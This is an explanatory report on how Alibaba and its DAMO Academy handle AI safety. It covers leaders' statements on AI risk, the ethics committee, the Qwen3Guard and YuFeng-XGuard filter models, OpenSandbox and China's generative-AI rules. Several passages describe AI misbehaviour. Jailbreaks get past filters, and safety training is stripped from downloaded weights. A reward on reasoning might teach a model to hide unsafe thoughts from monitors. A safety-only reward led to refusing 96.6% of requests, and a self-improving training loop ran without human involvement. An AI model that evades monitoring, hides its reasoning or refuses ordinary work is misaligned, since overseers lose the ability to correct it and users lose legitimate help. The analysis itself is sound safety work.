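# Alibaba and its DAMO Academy on AI safety, ethics and governance

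## Alibaba's AI groups and what its leaders have said about AI risk

Alibaba is a Chinese technology company that Jack Ma and his partners founded in Hangzhou in 1999 to help small businesses trade online. It runs the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall and rents out computing power. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) cites a Gartner ranking that placed it fourth in the world among cloud infrastructure providers by 2025 revenue. Since 2023 it has released Qwen, a family of large AI models whose Chinese name at launch was Tongyi Qianwen. How Alibaba handles the dangers of these models depends partly on who inside the company builds them and partly on what its leaders think the dangers are.

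### From DAMO Academy to Alibaba Token Hub

Alibaba's large models began at DAMO Academy, the research institute the company set up in October 2017, when it pledged to spend about $15 billion on research over three years. In 2021 DAMO's researchers produced two of the first very large Chinese models, PLUG and M6. PLUG was a language model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. M6 handled images as well as text, and the team scaled it to 10 trillion parameters, only a fraction of which were active at once. Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing business, then took over the work and launched Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023. DAMO continued other research, such as medical imaging.

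Alibaba moved its model teams again in 2026, after a run of departures. The Standard's *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI focused business group* reported that Lin Junyang, head of the Qwen model division, left in early March, the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year. On 16 March the company put its AI businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), led by its chief executive, Eddie Wu. A token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and cloud companies bill by the token. Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026) listed five existing units in the group: Tongyi Laboratory, which produced the models; a business line selling access to models; Qwen; the enterprise agent platform Wukong; and AI Innovation.

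In April, Alibaba made Tongyi Laboratory a full business unit, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). On 8 June it merged that unit with a laboratory that made video and world models, and named the result Token Foundry. The Chinese business outlet 字母榜 described Token Foundry in *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026) as a division inside ATH that Wu runs personally. Zhou Jingren, who had led the Tongyi models from the start, became Alibaba's chief scientist, with a new institute for frontier research. By September, Liu Dayiheng led the Qwen language model team, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*.

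Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) introduced "AI Labs and Applications", a financial reporting segment that combines the model laboratories with the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, an agent for office work. The segment is not a successor to ATH, although its name may suggest that. In its first quarter, it earned 3.3 billion yuan in revenue and lost 13.9 billion yuan on the company's adjusted measure.

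Alibaba's chief executive, Wu, directly manages both the people who train the models and the people who sell them. Alibaba also has an ethics committee and a governance laboratory, both older than any of these AI units. But in a memo quoted by The Standard, Wu gave the new ATH group a different job, which was to coordinate the AI businesses and "preserve the agility that lets us move fast". His view of AI risk therefore matters more than a chief executive's usually would.

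### Open weights and two kinds of risk

Alibaba is one of the largest suppliers of open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it, instead of keeping them on its own servers and selling access. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The technology reporter 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, counted more than 460 open Qwen models, three billion downloads and over 300,000 derivative models made by other people.

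Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. A company that hosts a model can block a request, cut off a suspicious customer or withdraw a faulty version, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. However, open weights let outside researchers examine a model much more closely than they could through a paid interface.

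"AI risk" often means one of two things. The first is harm from present uses of AI, such as fraud, leaked personal data, discrimination, false news and help with cyberattacks. These harms occur when a person misuses a system or the system does its job badly, and the remedies resemble ordinary product safety and policing. The second is loss of human control, in which AI systems become capable enough to pursue goals nobody chose for them and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. A company can work hard on the first and ignore the second, since measures such as filtering a chatbot's answers do little to control a system that can outplan its operators.

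### Ma and Musk in Shanghai, 2019

The best-known statement on AI risk by anyone at Alibaba came from Jack Ma, on stage with Elon Musk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, by Boreham and Ding, includes a full transcript. The transcript has errors, such as Ma's figure of "1,800 new babies" for China, but its passages on AI closely match the lightly edited quotations in Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019).

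Musk's worry was of the second kind. He said AI would be far smarter than the smartest human, and compared people trying to understand it to a chimpanzee trying to understand people. He said a millisecond is an eternity to a fast computer, and that human speech would sound to it like whale song. He also said technology was changing faster than people could understand it. He did not say that machines would plot against people or be hostile; he said "I hope they're nice." He proposed Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, as a way for people to at least go along for the ride.

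Ma began by doubting all forecasting, saying that 99.99 percent of human predictions turn out wrong and the rest come true by accident. "Including that one?" Musk asked. The joke is a fair rebuttal, because Ma's claim would discredit his own prediction that things will be fine as much as it discredits predictions of disaster. Musk later agreed that people predict badly and recommended trying to be less wrong.

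Ma then said, in the remark that made headlines, "I don't think artificial intelligence is a threat". He reasoned that young people will find solutions tomorrow to problems that have none today. He said that "college" smart people worried, while street-smart people like himself embraced change. Musk called this "famous last words" and pointed to video games, which had gone from two rectangles and a square to near-photographic worlds in four or five decades. Ma is right that people have solved many problems they could not solve at first, but they had time to do it, and Musk's point was that with AI they might not.

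Ma also argued that the thing Musk feared could not exist. People invented machines, and "humans can never create another animal that is smarter than humans", so control by machines was impossible. He had already offered a comparison: "Man cannot even make a mosquito so we should have confidence." If the argument worked it would settle the matter, because a system less able than people at everything is one that people can probably manage. Musk said he very much disagreed. Asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than they were, he gave computers. Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one, and a successor had then beaten AlphaGo 100 to 0. (Musk called the successor AlphaZero; it was AlphaGo Zero.)

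Those programs refute the general principle that a maker must outdo what he makes, because their programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol. They do not prove that a machine will surpass people at everything. Musk extrapolated to that conclusion by ranking tasks by their "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of ways things can go, from checkers to chess to Go and finally to reality. Computers had been mastering tasks with more and more degrees of freedom, so he expected them to master the rest. Making a mosquito is a test of biological engineering, which machines can surpass people without. A calculator outdoes any accountant at arithmetic, and building one did not require the ability to make a living cell.

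Ma also defended his view by distinguishing between being clever and being smart. Cleverness is academic and comes from knowledge, he said, while smartness comes from experience. "Computer have chips, man have the heart," and wisdom comes from the heart. Musk replied "definitely not". Ma needs the distinction to avoid contradicting himself, because elsewhere in the conversation he said he was sure that machines would be "much more clever" than people. But even with the distinction, he has conceded most of what Musk needed for his argument. A system could escape human control by being better at planning, persuasion and computer code, which all count as cleverness in Ma's terms, and lacking wisdom would hardly make it safer.

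Ma added that competing with a computer at Go is as stupid as racing a car on foot, and that people should do what they are good at. Musk asked him to name something people do better. Ma replied that computers were only one clever tool and that people would invent cleverer ones. Later he came closer to an example, saying that machines win wherever there is logic but that love has no reasons. None of this addresses the danger of AI, and the car comparison rather supports Musk, since people stay safe around cars because they steer them.

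Ma said several times that he hoped AI would help people know themselves. In his view, people had spent two centuries trying to understand the outside world, and AI would turn their attention inward. Musk never really answered this, though he did make a pun on "ai", which also spells the Chinese word for love. He did not need to answer, because AI could teach people a great deal about themselves and still escape their control.

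The remark of Ma's that got the least attention bears directly on the argument about loss of control. He said that what people call AI disasters would really be human mistakes, and that people "will be able to correct the mistakes and improve themselves". The argument is about whether the makers of a very capable system would still be able to correct a mistake with it. Ma assumed that they would. Musk's remarks on speed imply that they might not, but he did not press the point, and the talk moved on to population decline and human lifespan. Ma also predicted a working week of three days at four hours a day. Musk thought the last job would be writing AI software, until "eventually the AI will just write its own software".

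When Jack Ma discussed AI with Elon Musk in Shanghai in 2019, he was chairman of Alibaba Group (He and He, 2019, *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai*) and due to step down the next month (AFP, *Jack Ma takes on Elon Musk over future of Artificial Intelligence*). He announced no policy, said he was "not a tech guy" and mostly introduced his opinions as "my view". He spoke for "our company" once, to say that machines do better with logic and people do better without it, and his example was fraud detection at Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The exchange is evidence of what Alibaba's most famous founder believed in 2019, but it does not establish the company's position on AI safety, then or now.

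### Zhang, Wu and Tsai since 2023

Daniel Zhang (Zhang Yong), who was chairman and chief executive of Alibaba when it launched Tongyi Qianwen, spoke very differently from Jack Ma. Ma Qing (2023) reported in *Building secure, trusted AI*, for China Daily, that Zhang stressed the need to align AI development with social norms for the public's benefit at a conference in June 2023. Zhang credited improving laws and regulations with creating good conditions for AI, and Ma Qing noted that Alibaba had introduced principles for responsible AI that January. Safety researchers also use "align" to mean making a system pursue what its makers intend. Zhang's meaning was closer to responsible business conduct, and nothing in the report suggests that he had loss of control in mind.

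Eddie Wu has talked about machines smarter than people far more directly than either man, and he presents them as something to build. In a speech at Alibaba's annual cloud conference on 24 September 2025, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level general abilities, "now appears to be a certainty". ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI would then advance to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses humans and can "self-iterate and evolve". He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said AGI would free people from 80 percent of routine work and ASI would supply "super scientists" and "super engineers". ChinaTalk called the speech the first time that a major Chinese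 technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

It also reversed Ma's position. Six years after Ma, as Alibaba's chairman, said that people could never create anything smarter than themselves, its chief executive made doing so the company's goal. If Ma's view was ever a reason for Alibaba not to worry about AI, the company has abandoned it.

The 20 May 2026 letter to shareholders, signed by Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, opens by placing the company at "a critical inflection point" in the development of AGI. It covers agents, chips, cloud revenue and delivery times, but contains nothing on AI safety. The omission is weak evidence about what Alibaba does, since companies write such letters to explain strategy to investors, but it shows that Wu and Tsai thought they could tell shareholders that human-level AI was approaching without mentioning its dangers.

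Wu made larger forecasts when he returned to the cloud conference on 22 September 2026. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported his forecast that machines would do 99.9 percent of all cognitive work, as they already do 99.9 percent of physical work. Machines would then do about 1,000 times as much thinking as humans. Wu put the machine share today at under 3 percent, so even with no growth in human thinking, machine thinking would have to increase more than 30,000-fold. These figures are rough, and volume is an odd measure of thinking. The safety concern is that people in this future could check almost none of the thinking done on their behalf. Wu closed by saying that "the more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become". That holds as long as people direct the machines, but whether they will is disputed.

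At the same conference Liu Dayiheng described a first step towards the self-improving systems of Wu's 2025 speech. A post on the Chinese portal NetEase, 网易's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), set out how it worked. Qwen3.8-Max went through logs from internal testing and comments from users to find its own weaknesses. It then built a process for generating training data, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. Data that proved useful on a small model was used to train the large one. The loop ran for more than a month and completed 33 effective rounds. Together with other training techniques, it raised the model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis from 40 to 45. 李 wrote that people took no part in the process, and that Wu had called such recursive self-improvement the path to superintelligence.

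This is an early version of what Musk had predicted to Ma. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a flaw that enters in one round can shape the data for the next, and people who take no part in the rounds have fewer chances to notice it. According to 李, Wu said that AI must align with human culture, taste and values, but he was talking about models that handle sound, images and facial expressions.

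Wu gave this speech in a month when American laboratories were reporting dangers in their most advanced systems and calls for a slowdown were spreading. Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, asked Chinese laboratories to help control the pace of frontier development. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, gave the bluntest Chinese reply. He argued that Chinese developers have less computing power, so they may not yet be able to see the risks that Americans see, and they "may need to speed up their pace" until they can. He added that development and risk management had to be balanced. In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) reports that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, agreed that people at US laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is further along. This supports Xu's premise but not his conclusion, since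 a developer can prepare for a danger that others have reported without first producing it in its own systems.

Xu was speaking for Huawei, and Alibaba could not easily make the same argument. 李's report on the September conference placed Qwen3.8-Max in the same leading group as the strongest Claude and GPT models. If that ranking is right, Alibaba is already close enough to the frontier to look for what the American laboratories have found.

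## Alibaba's ethics committee, governance laboratory and model safeguards

One of three groups inside Alibaba would be responsible for looking for such dangers. AAIG is a laboratory that builds tools for detecting harmful content. The Technology Ethics Committee sets principles for AI and oversees how the company applies them. The AI Governance Center at AliResearch, Alibaba's policy research institute, studies regulation. The early work of the laboratory and the committee concerned online shopping more than large models.

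### The governance laboratory

Alibaba announced its AI governance laboratory, AAIG, on 13 July 2021. The laboratory had 120 researchers, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory*. Its aims included punishing conduct that harms merchants and users, according to uSMART's *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a stockbroker's news item. The researchers worked on adversarial learning, which hardens a system against inputs designed to fool it. They also studied whether algorithms treat people fairly and whether people can tell why an algorithm reached its result.

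The laboratory's main product was Green Net, a service that identifies risky content for businesses. By the launch, it was running in more than 200 applications inside and outside Alibaba, and over 10,000 business customers had used it. These figures don't measure how much harmful material the service caught or missed.

In June 2021 AAIG and Tsinghua University released the Adversarial Benchmark, which Synced called the first platform for testing AI attack and defence. An attack is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong result, such as a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. A defence is any method that keeps the result correct despite the alteration. Running the same attacks against many models shows which defences work. This matters for a service like Green Net because people who post forbidden material have a strong reason to disguise it.

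In January 2026, AAIG released a guard model, which checks another model's inputs and outputs. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) explains that the guard's first token is its verdict, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The guard then generates an explanation if the operator wants one. Operators can also add or narrow risk categories through instructions, without retraining the guard. The built-in policy has 28 categories, from drug crimes to unqualified medical advice, all of which concern a model's answers to people rather than actions it might take on its own.

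It is unclear who leads AAIG now. Neither account of its launch describes it as having any power over releases, and its known output is tools and tests that other teams can use or ignore.

### The Technology Ethics Committee

Alibaba formed the Technology Ethics Committee in September 2022. *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's news site Alizila, named chief technology officer Cheng Li as the committee's head. Seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy joined him, along with staff from DAMO Academy and the legal and compliance teams. Cheng said the committee aimed to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation".

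The committee proposed six principles, which Alibaba still uses. The company's current English names for them are people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance.

Cheng's main example was a shopping site that recommends products by how often people click on them and buy them. The algorithm shows products that already sell well to more people, so they sell even better, while a small merchant's new product never gets the views it needs to compete. Cheng said Alibaba had responded by building a special section for new products and training an algorithm to predict which products from small merchants were likely to grow, then directing shoppers to them. Alibaba thus applied the principle of inclusion by changing which products its ranking system favored, though Cheng gave no figures for how much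 business moved to small sellers.

The interview also covered privacy and deepfakes, and the worst harm Cheng discussed was a faked video that damages someone's reputation. None of this was close to loss of control. The safeguards Alibaba describes under its principles do not deal with a system that people cannot correct. The fifth principle was "trustable and accountable" in English in 2022, and the later "controllability" sounds closer to that problem, but the difference may only be one of translation.

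Eddie Wu expressed no greater concern about AI in June 2026. In his letter for that year's environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, which Alibaba's *Ratings & Awards* gives in English, he wrote that AI's "positive impacts will substantially outweigh the challenges". One important reason, he wrote, is that AI lets people measure and trace energy use and other resources more precisely. That is a reason to expect better resource accounting, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems will be safe.

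The ethics committee still exists. Alibaba's *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), the ESG report for the year to March 2026, adds that every business in the group now has its own standing body for technology ethics, but it does not name the committee's chair. Caixin's *Alibaba Elevates Tech Chief Wu Zeming to Leadership Committee* (2026) reports that Wu, now the chief technology officer, joined Alibaba's five-member partnership committee in June, and calls that committee the company's highest decision-making body. Alibaba has not confirmed whether the chief technology officer still chairs the ethics committee. If he does, the ethics committee's chair now also sits on the partnership committee.

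Two other Alibaba bodies have names that are easy to confuse with the ethics committee's. In April 2026, Eddie Wu created and took charge of a group-level technology committee focused on AI, which he announced in a reshuffle of technical leadership, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026). This committee is separate from the ethics committee. Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future* also lists a technology ethics working group, alongside groups for supply chains and diversity.

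On paper, a warning about a data leak would reach Alibaba's board faster than one about a dangerous model. Data security, privacy and cybersecurity teams report directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, where three-quarters of the members are independent directors. Technology ethics reports to a steering committee of managers, which answers to the board's Sustainability Committee, where a third of the members are independent.

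### AliResearch

The AI Governance Center belongs to AliResearch and writes about policy. Its director is Fu Hongyu, according to a University of Hong Kong biography (2025), and he was also head researcher of the ethics committee. This overlap may explain why outsiders confuse the two bodies. Fu's reports include *AI Security as A Global Public Good*, and he helped write an expert draft of a Chinese AI law. His work may influence the rules that Alibaba has to follow, but a policy centre has no obvious role in deciding whether a model is ready.

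Alibaba's policy writing comes closer to addressing very capable AI than its 2022 ethics agenda did. In the draft paper *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, Alibaba and a Tsinghua institute wrote that large language models mark a leap from narrow AI towards general AI, and that humanity faces shared challenges of ethics, order and security. Recognising this leap is a start, but it does not commit Alibaba to any action.

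### Ethics review and the power to stop a release

Alibaba's review process covers AI work that could endanger human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. According to the 2026 ESG report, reviewers identify and assess the risks, match the procedure to the technology and the level of risk, and monitor the project as it continues. The review also covers model weights, datasets and code that Alibaba plans to publish. The company explains that open-source projects spread widely and are hard to trace once released.

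The best part of this account is that it includes the weights, since Alibaba cannot recall them later. But the account describes a procedure and gives no results. Alibaba does not publish how many reviews it carried out, how many projects it changed or delayed, or who made the final decision. It also does not state that a failed review stops a release.

Alibaba is much more explicit about other risks. In the same report, it writes that new apps and features cannot go live until they pass a privacy and security review, and that security experts can veto the design of cloud products. The contrast suggests that ethics reviewers can only advise, but the company's separate internal rulebook for ethics review may give these reviewers more power than the summary mentions.

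A review that follows a project throughout would suit the month-long run in which Qwen3.8-Max improved itself. Alibaba described that run in September 2026, after the period the ESG report covers, so its next report will be the first in which it could disclose whether anyone reviewed the run.

### Rules for building and using Qwen

Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a page on the company's website, divides its safety work into five phases: algorithm design, model training, safety evaluation, content generation and use guidance. The ESG report describes most of this work in more detail. Its technology ethics chapter begins with research and training, so the main safeguard it describes for algorithm design is the ethics review.

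Alibaba favours training data from sources with clear ownership and lawful origins, then uses software and human checkers to remove discriminatory language and "bad values". Annotators label examples separately for usefulness and safety, with several rounds of cross-checking afterwards. Engineers then train the model in stages on preferred answers, so that it learns to recognise dangerous requests and respond safely. These are familiar procedures, but Alibaba gives no figures for them, such as how much data it removes or how often its annotators disagree.

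Safety testers try different types of risk and methods of attack, and they add questions as new threats appear. Engineers then fix the failures. Alibaba publishes a testing framework, S-Eval, which covers eight dimensions and 102 types of risk according to the ESG report. (AAIG counts nine dimensions and 28 categories in its own paper.) The company also held a security contest in which over 3,000 technical specialists ran tens of thousands of attack-and-defence tests. Alibaba gives no score that a model must reach before release, but its *Business integrity* says Qwen was among the first models certified under a national safety standard.

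During content generation, filters check both the user's input and the model's output. Alibaba puts visible labels on synthetic images and video, and hidden labels in the files to make their origin traceable. In the last phase, called use guidance, Alibaba explains the system's limits in service agreements and provides channels for complaints.

Some promises in Alibaba's documents are much easier to check than others. In its ESG report for the previous year, Alibaba wrote that it would "uphold rigorous standards in technological ethics and safety", an aim that no outsider could show it had missed. Its usage policy is easier to check because it names particular acts.

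The policy bans using Qwen to produce sexual material involving children, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud, spread disinformation or traffic people. It also bans surveillance and facial recognition without explicit consent, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education unless the law allows it. The list does not name biological or chemical weapons, although its general ban on causing harm would cover them.

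A qualified professional must review Qwen's output for high-risk decisions, such as those in healthcare, law and finance, before anyone finalises or shares it. Diagnosis and treatment need a licensed clinician. Alibaba tells users not to use Qwen for official law enforcement or predictive policing without explicit permission. It also lists critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its only rule there is a ban on interfering with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines. In all these cases, whoever deploys the model is responsible.

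Alibaba enforces the policy through automated checks, human review and user reports. Penalties range from warnings and content removal to account limits, suspension and legal action. The company gives no numbers for any of these measures. They also depend on the user having an account, which someone running a downloaded copy of Qwen does not need.

### Two layers of protection

Alibaba protects its models with safety training and filters. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines or redirects harmful requests. A filter, often a guard model, checks the conversation and can block it. Because the two fail in different ways, a filter may still detect a harmful answer when a clever prompt gets past the safety training. A filter can also be changed overnight when a new threat appears, whereas retraining the model takes longer.

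Alibaba has also worked on a method between the two, which reads a model's internal states and blocks harmful output before any of it appears. For agents, which act through tools as well as talking, it has released OpenSandbox, software that runs an agent in an isolated container, controls its network access and limits its resources. OpenSandbox is more relevant to loss of control than anything else Alibaba has published, because isolation works whatever the agent is trying to do, provided the sandbox is strong enough to hold that agent.

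### How Qwen3Guard works

Qwen3Guard, which the Qwen team released in 2025, is the best-documented of Alibaba's filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang et al., 2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, covering 119 languages and dialects.

The generative version takes as input a written safety policy, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation so far. It classifies either the user's latest message or the assistant's latest reply by severity and category, and for replies it also records whether the assistant refused. The categories are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and, for user messages only, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules).

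The severity labels are safe, unsafe and controversial. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the setting, and an operator can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find such cases, Zhao and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and had each pair label the other half. They marked an example controversial when the two models disagreed.

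The streaming version of Qwen3Guard checks the user's message, then rates every token of the reply as it appears. It flags the reply once it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the full answer would let the user read harmful text before checking it.

Training it required knowing the token at which an answer becomes harmful. The team cut harmful answers at each token and had several models continue from there. A token counted as the turning point if at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model judged the text up to that token already unsafe. The second test was needed because models may write something harmful after a harmless beginning.

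Zhao and colleagues scored the guards with F1, which combines precision, P (the share of flagged items that are harmful), and recall, R (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), shown here out of 100.

| Average F1 score | Qwen3Guard, generative, 8B | Best earlier guard model |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 68.4 |
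| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 63.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Multilingual responses | 77.6 | 74.0 |

These averages favour Qwen3Guard because the team counted whichever of its strict and loose modes scored higher on each test, a choice the other guards did not have. Using either mode alone, Qwen3Guard would have averaged about 86 on the English prompts, slightly below the best rival's 87. The team argues that tests differ in what they count as unsafe, and that a real operator would pick the mode that suits its own policy. That is fair, but an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the answers.

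Much of Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese prompts comes from one of the three tests, Alibaba's own set on politically sensitive topics, where it scored 88.6 and no rival passed 50. Without that set, its lead over the best rival would shrink from about 17 points to 5. The set covers a political category that the other guard models did not learn to enforce.

The streaming version scored about two points lower on average. In 86 percent of 813 test answers, its first flag came in the sentence where human annotators said the unsafe content began. It did worse on answers that included the model's written reasoning, catching the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

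The most useful experiments compare the two layers on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Zhao and colleagues tested it on mostly harmful prompts, many of them disguised. With its reasoning mode off and no extra protection, Qwen3-4B gave safe answers only 47.5 percent of the time, as judged by a larger Qwen model.

For the inner layer, the team used Qwen3Guard's classifications as a reward in further training. When the reward measured only safety, the model gave safe answers 99.7 percent of the time, but did so by refusing 96.6 percent of requests. The team then based the reward on how helpful the answer was, capping it at −5 for a refusal and −10 for anything unsafe. With this reward, the model gave safe answers 86.5 percent of the time and refused only 5.3 percent of requests, fewer than before the training.

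For the outer layer, the team left the model unchanged and used Stream Qwen3Guard to monitor it. When the guard flagged something, the system went back and steered the model to try again. This produced 85.7 percent safe answers, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. The two layers were about equally good, with roughly one answer in seven still unsafe under each. A second, more lenient judge rated both above 95 percent. With reasoning mode on, training did clearly better than filtering, at 83.4 percent to 72.0 percent. The team did not report a test of both layers together, although a careful company would use both.

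The training reward also penalised unsafe content in the model's written reasoning. This may teach a model to leave unsafe thoughts out of its reasoning but still act on them, so people monitoring the reasoning would see less. The team did not test whether this happened.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that determined users may get past Qwen3Guard by rephrasing or disguising a request. They do not say whether Alibaba uses the model in its own products, so its scores do not show how safe Alibaba's chatbot is.

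They are even less informative about downloaded copies of Qwen, because users can leave out the filter and undo the safety training. To collect unsafe answers for training YuFeng-XGuard, AAIG's own researchers used official models from Qwen and other developers, along with versions whose safety training had been removed.

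## How China's generative AI rules apply to Alibaba

Alibaba decides how strict its internal ethics reviews are, but the AI services it opens to the public in mainland China must meet government requirements. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, requires the company to register its algorithms. Since 2023, regulators have also tested the model behind a chatbot before the public may use it.

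### Filing the algorithm

The first of these rules took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a person sees on a shopping or video app. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file it within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the algorithm's type and use, a risk assessment and a summary for the public. The CAC or its provincial office checks that the documents are complete, then issues a filing number or explains its refusal within 30 working days.

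A company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct this. If it ignores the order, the regulator can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and stop it from posting new content. The fine is trivial for Alibaba, but a freeze on new content would badly hurt a shopping site. Taobao was on the CAC's first list of filed algorithms, in August 2022.

In January 2023 the deep synthesis rules extended the filing requirement to software that generates text, images, voice or video. The rules cover both companies that supply the technology and companies that run the finished service, so Alibaba has to file even when another company offers the chatbot under its own brand. The CAC's first deep synthesis list, in June 2023, had 41 entries, including algorithms from DAMO Academy. The listing showed that DAMO had filed with the regulator but gave little information about how the models behaved.

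### Filing the model

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures require a security assessment, as well as the algorithm filing, for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion. Regulators have built a second procedure, known as model filing, on that requirement.

Alibaba applies to the CAC's office in its home province, Zhejiang. It submits a safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules its annotators follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the central CAC does its own check. If a model fails, the company cannot release it to the public until it has fixed the model and the regulator has accepted it. A business that builds a product on an already filed model completes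 a simpler registration with the provincial office.

Alibaba unveiled Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023, but for its first months only invited users and business customers could try it. Eight other Chinese developers received clearance at the end of August. Alibaba announced its own clearance on 13 September and opened the chatbot to everyone that day.

After launch, a provider whose service generates illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the regulator. Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws have no applicable penalty, the regulator can warn the company and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

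### The test in numbers

The Interim Measures do not define a safe model. A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, did so, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants its filing accepted has every reason to follow it. The 2024 document set these minimums:

| What the company tests | Size of the test | Result it must reach |
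|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

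The company may run these tests itself or hire someone to do it. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern what the document calls socialist core values. These include subverting state power and harming national unity or the country's image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine. The questions a model should refuse come only from the first two groups, so the refusal test doesn't cover trade secrets or privacy.

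The 2024 document also told developers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. This is the closest the filing rules come to addressing loss of control, but the document set no question bank or pass rate for any of these risks, so a model capable of escaping human supervision could still pass.

Alibaba describes Qwen's certification under the national standard as "enhanced-level", which suggests requirements beyond the basic ones. But the company does not say who issued the certificate, when, or what the higher level adds, so it is hard to use as evidence of anything beyond the ordinary filing.

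### Labels, companions and ethics committees

Since 1 September 2025, Qwen services must also label the content they generate. Synthetic text, images, audio and video must have a visible label, and the file's metadata must include a hidden one that identifies the provider. Alibaba may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but Alibaba must keep a record for at least six months.

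Companies submit their labelling arrangements along with their filings, and app stores check those arrangements before listing an app. Alibaba's video site, Youku, must also look for hidden labels in what users upload and warn viewers about content that is, or appears to be, synthetic. Several agencies can punish violations under existing laws.

AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two sets of rules that followed in April 2026. The first has governed AI companions since 15 July. It bans virtual partners and family members for minors, and requires a parent's consent for users under 14. When a user is in danger, such as from suicidal thoughts, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation, but the final version dropped that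 requirement.

These rules apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They exempt tutoring bots and office assistants, so they don't cover most of what people do with Qwen. They are more likely to cover Alibaba's Tongyi Xingchen, a tool launched in 2023 for building role-playing characters.

The second set of rules requires companies to have AI ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. A company can pay an outside centre to review its projects, but the same centre cannot do both reviews for one project. Alibaba has had an ethics committee since 2022, so the main change for it is that some projects may need the expert review. How much that matters depends on details that regulators have yet to settle, including which skills reviewers need.

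Standards for AI agents may come next. TC260, the national committee that writes these standards, published a 90-page report on agents this spring and proposed eight new standards. According to AI Safety in China, the report deals mostly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If these became requirements, they would affect Alibaba's agent products more directly than any rule now in force.

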